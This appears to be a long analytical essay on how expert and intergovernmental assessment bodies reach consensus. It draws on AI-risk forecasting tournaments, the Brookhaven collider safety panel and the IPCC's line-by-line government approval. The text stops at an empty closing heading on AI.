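People give more weight to a statement when the person making it would have preferred to deny it. Suppose a reader thinks a warning about AI is as likely to be true as false. The cybersecurity agency, whose budget would grow, would sign the warning nine times in ten if it were true and six times in ten if it were false, so its signature alone would raise the reader's estimate of the probability that the warning is true from 50 to 60 per cent. The trade ministry, which would rather deny the warning, would sign seven times in ten if it were true and only once in ten if it were false, so its signature alone would raise the estimate to about 88 per cent.

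Suppose the drafters get the ministry to sign by changing "will probably" to "could". The ministry would sign that sentence whatever the facts were, so its signature is no longer evidence that the sentence is true. A rival's signature is good evidence only for a claim the rival would have refused to sign if it were false. Concessions tend to remove such claims, and readers who see ten signatures under a vague sentence may trust it more than they should.

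Scientists can also lend a text credibility without being rivals. Bommasani proposes that consensus be formed at NeurIPS, a large annual conference of AI researchers that more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. Under the proposal, the process must be legitimate, meaning that the participants are scientists and that scientists can easily take part. The result must also be credible, meaning that it comes from such a process, rests on evidence and reflects expert agreement without outside coercion. Bommasani considers the international AI summits too political for this, and thinks the International AI Safety Report should keep summarising evidence and leave others to form consensus.

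The conference would begin with cheap trials. A standing working group would meet during the year and present its conclusions at the conference, and a special track would invite papers that try to settle or explain disagreements. The organisers would also hold debates and survey researchers before and after the event. The surveys may be the most useful part, because they would record what researchers thought before anyone asked them to agree on a text, and few assessment bodies have such a record.

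The weak point is the conference's dependence on the AI industry, which supplies much of its funding, many of its participants and some of its leaders. Bommasani thinks the organisers can manage this much as they manage conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. That seems optimistic, because a reviewer with a conflict can hand the paper to somebody else, but the organisers have no such option when the whole conference depends on the companies' money.

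Expert agreement sometimes seems to settle a public argument. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a United Nations University policy brief (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs et al., 2025), gives the example of genetically modified crops. Decades of studies converged on the view that approved crops carry no greater health risk than conventional ones, and the World Health Organization and the National Academies endorsed that view. The debate has since largely moved to ethics, economics and governance. But the studies might have had this effect without the endorsements.

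### Governments that have approved a text

A government will look foolish if its delegates approve a sentence and its negotiators later call it unproven, because opposition parties, journalists and other governments can quote the approved sentence back. Bommasani writes that once governments have endorsed a climate summary, they are not supposed to reopen its content in the UN climate talks, and borrows the phrase "perceived binding force" for this effect. Velasco and colleagues credit line-by-line approval with securing "political buy-in" from all 195 participating governments.

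A government is bound only by the wording it signed, so if its delegates held out for "could", it has committed to very little. A new government may also not feel bound by its predecessor's signature. Bommasani contrasts US Vice-President Kamala Harris, who promised at the 2023 AI summit to address the full range of AI risks, with her successor J.D. Vance, who said at the 2025 summit that he had come to talk about opportunity and not safety. Neither was withdrawing from a signed assessment, but a US signature from 2023 would have had to survive that change of policy.

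Governments can also reject an assessment once it is finished. Velasco and colleagues describe an international assessment of agricultural science, carried out between 2005 and 2008, that favoured ecological farming and criticised industrial agriculture. Several governments, including those of the United States, Canada and Australia, rejected the final version even though more than 400 experts had contributed. The brief attributes the rejections to economic interests and entrenched policy positions.

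The ownership argument hardly applies to the main international reports on AI. The advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gave "technical feedback only", and the UN panel doesn't need any government's approval. A minister can therefore reject the conclusions of the report or the UN panel without contradicting anything the government has signed.

Some supporters of these bodies acknowledge that greater acceptance has drawbacks. Velasco and colleagues note that government involvement may shape what a climate summary emphasises or softens, and that approval slows the work. Ho and colleagues wanted broad geographic representation for legitimacy but warned that it might make meaningful agreement harder to reach. They also pointed out that AI, unlike climate, has no robust scientific discipline to buffer it against political interests. They concluded that a commission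 might fail to build consensus, and that less formal panels with less political authority might cope better with the pace of change.

Whether wider acceptance is worth the lost information depends on what readers will do with the report. Suppose ten governments would each act on a risk of 15 per cent or more. An expert report puts the risk at 17 per cent and three governments believe it, while a negotiated report puts it at 6 per cent and all ten believe it. Three governments would act on the expert report and none on the negotiated one. If the threshold for action were 5 per cent instead, all ten would act on the negotiated report and still only three on the expert report.

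### Whether approval changes policy

To show that government approval gives assessments more influence on policy, researchers would need pairs of assessments with similar findings and publication dates, only one of which governments had approved. They could then count the laws, budgets and treaty texts that relied on each. A rougher test would compare the climate panel's approved summaries with the chapters they summarize. If approval matters, governments should act more often on findings in the summary than on equally important ones that appear only in the chapters. But ministers are also more likely to read a summary, which could explain the same result, so the test would need a second body whose experts write the summary without government approval.

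An experiment would be cheaper. Researchers could show officials the same finding, tell half that governments had approved it and half that only experts had, and ask what they would do. The difference between the two groups' answers would measure how persuasive government approval is, though officials don't always do what they say they would.

Supporters of consensus bodies tend to argue from single cases. Velasco and colleagues write in their brief that bodies with a direct mandate from the General Assembly achieve "higher uptake in negotiations", but they don't compare those bodies systematically with others, and a mandate to start work is different from approval of the result. Velasco also heads AI policy at a UN office, so the brief is not a disinterested source. Both the brief and Bommasani link the climate panel's reports to the Paris Agreement. Governments that already wanted a treaty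 had reason to approve a strong summary, so the link doesn't show that approval helped bring about the agreement.

One of the brief's own examples suggests that a body can have influence without line-by-line approval. In 1955 the UN set up a scientific committee on atomic radiation, whose experts member states nominate. Velasco and colleagues credit the committee with fundamentally shaping the world's radiation safety standards, and they say the climate panel introduced line-by-line approval more than thirty years later.

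## The argument that membership decides the estimate

A minister who wants a reassuring report on AI can appoint people who already think the risk is small and let them write what they believe. The minister doesn't have to edit the draft, and no member has to make a concession. A worried minister can get an alarming report in the same way, as American officials arguably did in 1976 when they asked Team B, a group of known hawks, to reassess the Soviet threat.

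On this view, most distortion comes from who sits on a panel and who staffs it, and the later argument over wording changes little. Its organisers must decide whom to ask, what counts as expertise and how much work to demand, and each choice can shift the estimate even if they don't intend it to.

### From the invitation to the first draft

A ministry that has to nominate one expert will probably name somebody it has worked with, and has little reason to choose someone who might embarrass it. An open call, like the one that drew more than 2,600 applications for the UN panel, weakens the ministries' influence. But somebody still has to cut the list to 40, and people who think such panels are a waste of time don't apply.

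Volunteers can differ greatly from everyone else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people at a Harvard event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before anyone had spoken, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment was 50 per cent, which was high compared with similar surveys of experts and the public. This audience was not a panel of experts, but a body that relies on volunteers has a milder form of the same problem.

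Organisers also decide which disciplines are represented on a panel. To judge the risk of an AI-assisted attack on a hospital, a panel needs to know what the software can do, how quickly the hospital could restore its systems and whether criminals would attempt the attack. A panel of machine-learning researchers could produce a good capability estimate but would have to guess at much of the threat estimate.

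Even among AI researchers, the estimate of risk can depend on who counts as an expert. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. An organiser who selects only for skill in machine learning will therefore tend to get a lower estimate than one who also requires knowledge of safety research. The survey doesn't settle which estimate is better, because concern about catastrophe could be either a result of reading about safety or a reason for reading about it.

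Some people can't afford to serve on a panel. An AI company or well-funded institute can pay an employee to spend several weeks a year on one, whereas a hospital engineer may have to use holiday. The panel will then hear less from the people who would have to deal with an attack.

A rule can exclude the employees of AI companies, as the EU panel's does, but academics may own shares, work as consultants or depend on a company for grants and access to its models. It is hard to tell how much such ties matter, because companies tend to hire people who already think well of their products. Researchers can study the problem in American drug advisory committees, where members with and without ties to a drug's maker sometimes vote on the same evidence. They can also compare members who have ties only to the maker with members who have ties to its rivals as well. If the second group favours the drug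 less, general enthusiasm for new drugs is a less likely explanation for the first group's votes.

The order of voting can also matter on these committees. A member who votes aloud after nine colleagues may follow them, so ten votes in favour could reflect only two or three separate judgements. Simultaneous voting prevents members from following earlier votes, although they may still have influenced one another in the discussion.

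Staff influence the estimate too. An official on loan to a secretariat will eventually return to a ministry that decides on promotions, and may draft with that ministry's preferences in mind. Whoever writes the first draft also chooses which questions it covers. If the draft describes how attackers could use AI but leaves out how hospitals could use it, members can argue about the omission only if they notice it.

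This influence is probably greatest over members who are new to the subject. After the Harvard event, the audience's median estimate had risen to 70 per cent. Among people with little prior familiarity, 60 per cent raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, 20 per cent lowered their estimates and none raised them. A body of generalists, such as the President's science council, may therefore depend heavily on whoever briefs it.

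### Why forty members may be worth three

A panel of 40 is much more reliable than a panel of three if its members make mistakes independently. But people who trained in the same departments, read the same papers and rely on the same tests will often make the same mistakes.

Each member's error has a part that everybody shares and a part that is peculiar to that member. Averaging cancels much of the peculiar part and leaves the shared part as it was. If s² is the variance of one member's error, r is the correlation between any two members' errors and n is the number of members, then

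variance of the mean's error = r s² + (1 − r) s² / n

With m independent members, the variance would be s²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the number of independent members that the panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

For 40 members and a correlation of 0.3, this is 40 divided by 12.7, or about 3.1 independent members. Another 40 members of the same kind would raise it only to 3.2, and no panel with that correlation can exceed 1/r, or 3.3. The 0.3 is an assumption, and measuring the real correlation would take many questions with known answers. Even at 0.1, though, 40 members are equivalent to only about eight independent ones.

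If each member's estimate is typically wrong by 20 percentage points, the mean of 40 independent estimates would typically be wrong by about 3 points. The mean would typically be wrong by about 11 points if the members' errors had a correlation of 0.3.

The spread of the members' estimates does not reveal a shared error, because such an error moves them all in the same direction. A statistician who assumed that the members were independent would calculate from the spread that the mean was likely to be wrong by only 2.6 points. A reader who trusts the estimate because 40 experts roughly agree makes the same mistake.

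Adding members from a different community improves a panel's estimate much more than adding members from the same one. If 20 members come from one community and 20 from another, with a correlation of 0.3 within each community and none between them, the panel is worth about six independent members. This assumes that both communities are equally accurate. By the same arithmetic, agreement among panels that share members is weaker evidence than agreement among separate panels.

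### The persuasion tournament

If discussion brought people's estimates together, the choice of members would matter less. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether it does in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were "superforecasters", who had done well in earlier contests to forecast short-term events, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and related subjects.

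Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in separate groups of experts and superforecasters, and could revise them. Finally, they saw the other groups' forecasts and arguments and could revise again, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. Nobody will know for decades who was right about 2100, so the institute rewarded participants for persuasive arguments and for predicting what the others would say.

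Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the final medians for harm from AI. They come from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Harm caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
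| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They think this looks more like people searching for confirmation when there was little risk of being proved wrong than like people weighing elusive evidence. People who were very worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were.

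The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together a "concerned" group, which put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and a "sceptical" group, which put it at 0.12 per cent. The groups looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds the most. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, neither group changed its view substantially, and they expected one of the best questions to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

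A few appointments could therefore change an estimate greatly. Suppose an assessment body publishes the median estimate of its 40 members, and each member gives the tournament median for their group. With 21 AI experts and 19 superforecasters, the body would put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 per cent. If two superforecasters replaced two experts, the figure would fall to 2.13 per cent. In practice, estimates vary within each group, so the change would be less abrupt. Under a unanimity rule, somebody who wanted a figure near 2 per cent would need to appoint only one member.

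The tournament may make people look more stubborn than they are. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the argument in the meantime. Another had wanted calls instead of comment threads. Assessment bodies meet in person and have staff to chase replies, but they rarely pay their members to persuade one another.

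The expert group was also unusual. Readers of the announcement pointed out that, according to the full report, 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. A different recruiter might have found AI experts whose median estimate was much lower. This weakens the tournament as evidence of what experts in general believe, but it is a good example of how recruitment can affect an estimate.

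### If one group is right

The two groups may disagree because one of them knows more. If so, a panel drawn only from that group would give a better estimate than a mixed panel, and it would be unfair to call its membership a source of distortion.

Some of the tournament's questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172, including four on AI progress. Three were about AI systems' scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 per cent probability and experts 8.6 per cent. Across all four questions, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent and superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

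AI experts therefore made the better capability estimates. But experts also expected more progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, and there they were less accurate. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Experts may expect fast progress in whatever field they work in, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen. With so few questions, it is hard to tell whether the AI experts did better because of this tendency or because they knew more about AI.

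Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate overall. Accuracy on these questions was also almost uncorrelated with people's views on long-term risk, so the results don't yet show whose threat estimate to trust.

The institute had hoped that skill at predicting other participants' forecasts would identify the better forecasters. The people who were best at this gave lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the top fifth had a median estimate of 3 per cent for a catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12 per cent for the whole group, but that top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters did better than experts at this task because they were good at predicting each other's forecasts, perhaps only because they belong to a small community and talk a lot.

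Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, and adding more of either would not have corrected this shared error. Across all the resolved questions, though, the median forecasts were clearly more accurate than those of typical individuals, so the errors were not entirely shared.

Suppose the true chance of an AI catastrophe is either 12 or 2.13 per cent, and a panel's organiser doesn't know which group is right. A panel drawn from one group has a squared error of zero if that group is right and about 97 if it is wrong. The average of the two figures has a squared error of about 24 in either case. Appointing a single group therefore beats an equal mixture only if the organiser is more than 75 per cent sure which group is right. The tournament's results so far don't justify that much confidence in either group.

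### A laboratory that judged its own experiment

Participants in the tournament had little to gain from a high or a low answer, but the physicists who assessed the Brookhaven collider in 1999 had more at stake.

The US Department of Energy's Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes gold nuclei together. When readers of *Scientific American* asked whether it could create a black hole, the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it couldn't, but that it might produce "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A stable strangelet with a negative charge could attract and absorb one nucleus after another until it had converted the whole Earth. Wilczek called this implausible, but the press reported it. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the laboratory's director asked four physicists,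 including Wilczek, for a report before the end of the month.

Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, cites Judge Richard Posner's observation that each of the panel's four members either planned to take part in the collider's work or wanted its results for their own theories. Before the panel had finished, one member, Robert Jaffe, told a student newspaper that the safety question was absurd. He said the director had to take it seriously because ignoring it would have damaged the laboratory's reputation.

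The panel reported in September 1999 that well-established theory excluded a catastrophe. It also argued from the Moon, which fast heavy nuclei from space have struck for billions of years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, one of them would probably have destroyed the Moon by now. On the panel's most cautious assumptions, the Moon's survival therefore implied a risk of at most about one in 10,000 over the collider's ten-year life. The panel described this as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

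A bound is different from an estimate. The real risk could have been anything from zero to one in 10,000, and Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, accepted that it was zero if current theory was correct. But anyone who offers a bound alone as reassurance should be willing to go ahead even if the risk is as high as the bound. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied such bounds by the six billion people then alive. A bound of one in 10,000 gives 600,000 expected deaths. Another team of physicists had calculated a bound of about one in 50 million, which still gives 120. Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

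Kent later guessed at how the panel had gone wrong. On the panel's most cautious assumptions, if the collider were almost certain to cause a catastrophe, about 10,000 dangerous strangelets should have formed on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving would then have been e^−10,000, which is practically zero. But if the collider's risk were one in 10,000, only one such strangelet should have formed, and the Moon would have had a 37 per cent chance (e^−1) of surviving. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against near-certain disaster but very weak evidence against a risk of one in 10,000.

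After Kent raised these objections, the panel revised its report. It refined the calculation, which lowered the bound to one in 100,000, and removed the word "comfortable". In the revised *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues decline to decide what level of risk is acceptable and rest their case on theory. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) wrote that they had considerably changed the basis of their argument. Kent believed the government had authorised the collider partly because of the original version. Kent knew of no attempt to seek approval again, and in April 2003 the laboratory's website still linked to the original.

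None of this shows that the collider was dangerous. Kent objected to the bounds but did not dispute the theoretical arguments. The panel's weakest judgement was about how small a risk has to be to be acceptable, which is not a question of physics. Johnson notes that American regulators often intervene when a product has a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. Kent drew a comparison with British rules on nuclear waste to argue that the risk of destroying the Earth should be far below one in a million billion per year.

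It is less clear that the panel's interest in the collider caused the mistake. Kent suspected confusion, and four disinterested physicists with no training in risk analysis might have been confused in the same way. The other team included scientists at CERN, the European laboratory, which planned a similar experiment. The team claimed that the collider could run safely for 500 million years, although its bound allowed a high probability of disaster in that time. Because the two teams had the same training and similar interests, their shared mistake doesn't show whether training or interests were to blame. It does suggest that a second panel of the same kind is a poor check on the first.

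A panel of people with no stake in the outcome would also have known less about strangelets. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) recounts that one member, Jack Sandweiss, had led a search for strangelets at Brookhaven, and that Jaffe had helped develop the idea of strange matter in 1984. The two teams of physicists also found weaknesses in each other's models. Likewise, the engineers who build an AI system tend to know the most about it. An assessment body that excludes everyone with a stake may lose the people best able to spot technical mistakes.

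But an assessment body can question interested experts without giving them seats. Sandweiss and Jaffe could have explained the physics to a panel that included risk specialists, and that panel could have decided whether one in 10,000 was comfortable. Kent wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to join the debate, and an acceptable level of risk to be agreed well before anyone proposed to run it. Excluding everyone with ties might still go too far, since Kent severely criticised CERN's scientists in a paper that acknowledged CERN's financial support.

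This division of labour works best when outsiders can check what the insiders tell them. Kent found the panel's mistake by reading its published report, but an outsider who doubts a company's claims about an unreleased AI model usually needs the company's permission to test the model.

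## What the climate panel's record shows about government approval

Researchers can use the IPCC's records to test whether governments weaken a scientific text when they approve it. After finishing a report, the panel releases the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, so researchers can compare what the scientists wrote with what governments accepted. The panel's reports go back to 1990, so researchers can also check some of the projections against later observations.

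### What delegates and authors can refuse

An IPCC assessment takes several years. Governments first agree an outline, and De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* reports that oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" even at this stage. Three working groups of scientists then write the chapters, one on the physical science, one on the impacts of climate change, and one on ways of limiting it. Each group produces a report of more than 1,000 pages, and its scientific co-chairs oversee a Summary for Policymakers of about 30 pages. Governments approve this summary line by line at a meeting that usually lasts about a week.

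At the meeting, delegates see each sentence on a screen, and some of the authors sit on the podium to defend it. Delegates propose changes, and the authors suggest wording that still matches the chapters. Delegates who stay silent in the main hall are counted as agreeing. If a few delegates remain unhappy, they join the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the hall. If many do, the chair sends the sentence to a contact group led by two delegates, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

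Under the IPCC (2018) procedures, the summary must be consistent with the chapters, but the chapters' coordinating lead authors only "should be consulted" about this. In practice, these authors have something close to a veto over changes. De Pryck writes that accepting a change without their consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, describes them as the designated judges of whether a revision fits the underlying report.

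The authors can therefore refuse a sentence that contradicts their chapters, but they can't insist on keeping one that the chapters support. If a dispute drags on, the summary can record the differing views in a footnote, but delegates dislike being named there and usually ask for their reservations to go in the minutes. Delegates can also agree to delete the sentence. In 2014 they came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from the Synthesis Report, which combines the work of the three groups. The philosopher John Broome, one of its authors, recalled that delegates became "suddenly more cooperative" when the authors threatened to resign. Under these rules, approval should seldom add errors to a summary, but it can easily remove findings.

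Most governments say little at approval sessions. Hughes counted 177 countries that had attended at least one session for a synthesis report, and 104 of them sent a single delegate, who can't sit in two contact groups at once. In the sessions on the three most recent working group reports, the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59 per cent of the recorded interventions. A finding's survival probably depends on whether it troubles one of the 30 or so governments that regularly take part.

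### Drafts compared with approved summaries

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the drafts that governments received with the final versions of eight summaries from 2007 to 2014. All eight grew, by 17 to 53 per cent. This doesn't show that they became stronger, because caveats also add words. In six of the eight, the ratio of words deleted to words added was below 0.2. The exceptions, both from unusually bitter sessions, were the 2007 summary on impacts (0.47) and the 2014 summary on mitigation (0.33).

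Mach and colleagues traced 886 revisions to the 2014 summary on impacts. The summary's authors made 598 of them before the approval session, while answering governments' written comments, and 288 were made during the session. The researchers classified each revision under up to two purposes, such as clarity or policy relevance. The category closest to dilution, "degree of qualification", made up about 6 per cent of the purposes during the session and 5 per cent before it.

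These figures don't suggest that delegates mainly added hedges. But the category counts added and removed hedges together, and a change labelled "emphasis" could also weaken a finding. The researchers were also judging a process they knew as insiders. One of them, Christopher Field, had co-chaired the working group that produced the summary.

De Pryck describes authors and IPCC officials checking before a session whether a statement crosses a "red line" for some government. This may lead them to censor themselves in ways that a comparison of drafts can't detect.

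At other times authors expect opposition and prepare for it. *Changing climate change* follows the carbon budget, the idea that each level of warming corresponds roughly to a total amount of carbon dioxide emitted. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to cumulative emissions at the 2013 session on physical science. The chapter's authors had heard rumours of this and had written with it in mind. Governments approved the carbon budget last of all, although it has large consequences for oil producers and any of them could have blocked it. By Mach and colleagues' count, the findings on cumulative emissions grew from 145 words to 275.

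De Pryck (2021), in *Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making*, studied how governments approved the summary of the 2014 Synthesis Report. De Pryck concluded that they reached consensus on the document as a whole rather than on individual statements, through compromises built up over several stages. A delegate may accept a paragraph they dislike because the document also includes one they want. If so, a weak sentence often can't be traced to one government's objection.

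Delegates can also accept material at one session and reject it at another. At the session on impacts, they approved a box about Article 2 of the UN climate convention, which commits governments to preventing dangerous interference with the climate. That box grew by a third during the session. Later that year, delegates removed a 156-word box on the same subject from the Synthesis Report's summary. Mach and colleagues attribute such differences partly to how well the chairs manage a meeting.

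### The Berlin session

In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the summary on mitigation. The draft included figures showing emissions from countries grouped by income. *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies* (Howard, 2014) reports that David Victor, a lead author, said Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia were among those who objected. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. Sorting countries by income would have separated fast-growing economies from the poorest countries and made it easier to ask the fast-growing economies for larger cuts.

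Third World Resurgence reports that several developing countries also objected to the method, saying that grouping countries by income was inconsistent with the IPCC's usual practice of grouping them by region or as developed and developing. A contact group met over three days but failed to agree. Mach and colleagues count three figures and ten figure panels removed from the summary, while Hughes puts the number of figures at four.

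The section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist and one of the report's authors, wrote that the contact group would approve only text that made no government uncomfortable. Governments were treating the report's wording almost exactly as Underdal's law says they treat fishing quotas.

Richer countries also wanted sentences removed. Hughes reproduces a comment on the draft, in line with developed countries' positions, that called a passage about developed countries' historical responsibility "biased and factually incorrect", citing developing countries' 48 per cent share of emissions between 1850 and 2010. China complained that the draft dwelt on emissions growth since 2000 and neglected long-run emissions per person. All these figures could be correct, but the choice among them affects which countries appear to blame.

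Three papers in *Science* that July reached different conclusions. Victor and two colleagues printed one of the deleted charts, which showed that much of the recent growth in emissions came from Asia. Victor told Howard that bodies requiring consensus handle politically difficult subjects badly, and that the public should rely more on national assessments. Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha replied in *Political implications of data presentation* that insulating scientists from governments would make the summary less relevant, and that approval gives it an authority that ordinary technical reports lack. They wanted scientists and officials to start talking earlier.

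Victor doubted this would help, because almost none of the 38,000 comments on the drafts had hinted at the fight over data on individual countries. But the comments Hughes reproduces show governments arguing over how to group countries, so the authors had some warning.

Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group, wrote with Jan Minx in the third paper that future reports should allow for different perspectives on policy questions. According to Carbon Brief, he also defended the Berlin summary as scientifically credible because its authors had kept it consistent with the chapters. The Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* explains that deletions from the summary don't affect the chapters or the longer Technical Summary. The deleted figures therefore remained available in the full report, but a minister who read only the summary would not know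 about them.

The authority that Dubash and colleagues value has limits. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a report on 1.5 °C of warming, then had the minutes record that its approval was not an endorsement of all the report's findings. Later that year it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a proposal for the UN climate talks to "welcome" the report.

### Responsibility and risk

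The Berlin deletions concerned who had caused emissions and who might have to cut them. They didn't change any estimate of how much the climate would warm or how much harm this would do. De Pryck and Hughes, in *Intergovernmental Expert Organizations as pre-negotiation sites*, find that the most controversial items at approval sessions are those that bear on the UN negotiations. In the 2022 session on mitigation, for example, Saudi Arabia tried seven times to insert the word "unabated" into sentences about reducing emissions, which would have allowed for fossil fuels whose carbon dioxide is captured.

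Governments have also tried to change estimates. In the IPCC's standard terms for likelihood, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" at least 90. O'Reilly's *Uncertainty* calls these terms calibrated language. In 2007 the draft said that human emissions had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming, and China and Saudi Arabia proposed weakening this, for instance by removing "very". The approved summary kept "very likely". The authors could defend the phrase by pointing to their chapter. Grouping countries by income could not be defended in the same way, because no chapter could show that a summary needed those groups.

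The deleted box on Article 2 was closer to a risk estimate than to a statement of responsibility, so government approval can also remove material about risk. Still, an AI body with the same procedure would probably find it harder to keep a table showing whose models failed a safety test than an estimate of how often such models fail.

### The missing ice in the sea-level range

Government delegates had little to do with the IPCC's most criticised risk estimate. The panel's 2001 report projected that sea level would rise 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100, and its 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. Anyone comparing the upper figures would have thought that the worst case was now about 30 centimetres lower.

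But the 2007 range left out future rapid changes in how ice sheets flow. Glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica had begun sliding into the sea faster than scientists expected, and the available models couldn't reproduce this. The authors decided that published research gave them no basis for a projection, so they assumed that ice would keep flowing at the rates observed between 1993 and 2003. The summary disclosed this and added that the upper figures would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher if ice flow increased in step with temperature, and that even larger values were possible. Few people who quoted the range were likely to repeat these qualifications.

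Oppenheimer and colleagues objected later that year, in *The Limits of Consensus*, that the search for consensus favours expected outcomes over extreme ones, a point Bommasani has since accepted. A numerical range then becomes fixed in policymakers' minds, even if it omits the least understood danger. Now that the basic science was established, the paper argued, governments also needed to hear about extreme possibilities on which experts couldn't agree. It recommended using evidence from the distant past and the judgement of individual experts where models fell short, and called for the IPCC to report where its authors had disagreed.

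*The Rapid Disintegration of Projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) uses interviews with participants and IPCC documents to examine why the 2007 report made no projection for the West Antarctic ice sheet. New observations had made the report's scientists less certain than their predecessors, and the way the IPCC had chosen people and divided them into writing groups had made agreement harder. This fits the argument about membership better than the one about vetoes.

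The projections then rose. For the highest emissions, the 2013 report gave a range of 52 to 98 centimetres by 2100, and a special report in 2019 gave 61 to 110. The 2021 report gave a likely range of 63 to 101 centimetres. It stated separately, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out.

Delegates approved the two-metre statement line by line, as they had the 2007 range, so the difference came mainly from the text the authors gave them. The comparison isn't conclusive, because many governments had also become more worried about the climate by 2021. The later ranges also don't prove that the authors misjudged the evidence they had in 2007, since much of the research on ice sheets came afterwards. The stronger criticism is that the authors already knew of a serious danger and published a headline range that excluded it.

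### Caution among scientists

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued in *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* that the sea-level case was part of a pattern. They reviewed studies comparing projections with observations. Between 1993 and 2006, for example, satellites measured sea level rising by about 3.3 millimetres a year, when the IPCC's best estimate had been below two. Arctic sea ice had also shrunk faster than most models projected. They found some overestimates, but fewer, and concluded that climate scientists tend to err towards the less alarming answer.

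Their explanation is that scientists value restraint, scepticism and dispassion, so a dramatic claim seems less scientific than a dull one and they ask for more evidence before publishing it. An energy ministry that demanded extra proof of an unwelcome finding would have a similar effect, but the effect can occur without any government involvement. One of their examples is the forecasting of Arctic ozone loss, and governments don't approve the international ozone assessments line by line.

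Politics could still influence scientists indirectly. Opponents had accused climate researchers of alarmism for two decades, and an author who expects a week of hostile questions may write more cautiously from the start. Readers can't tell from the draft whether that caution came from political pressure or scientific habit.

The projections have often been accurate, and some have been too high. In 1990 the IPCC expected about 0.3 °C of warming per decade if emissions continued to grow as usual, and the actual rate has been nearer 0.2. For the years from 1998 to 2012, 111 of the 114 model runs examined in the 2013 report showed more warming than was measured. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) tested 17 temperature projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with observed warming, and 14 were after correcting for differences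 between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate.

The IPCC has also badly overstated a risk. A chapter of its 2007 report on impacts said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim didn't appear in the summary that governments approved line by line, but one case can't show that approval would have caught the error.

Temperature projections have therefore done fairly well, while the clearest underestimates are of ice loss and sea level rise. This suggests that the projections run low because authors tend to leave out processes they can't model, including some that melt ice, which is a narrower explanation than a general dislike of drama. *What is the IPCC's assessment style and what shaped it?* likewise looks for the origins of the panel's methods in the scientific obstacles it faced as well as in politics.

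The evidence for a general bias is also less independent than it looks, because Oppenheimer helped write all three papers that argue for it. A better test would list every projection in the older summaries, set the scoring rules in advance, and count both overestimates and underestimates.

### How far the comparison extends to AI

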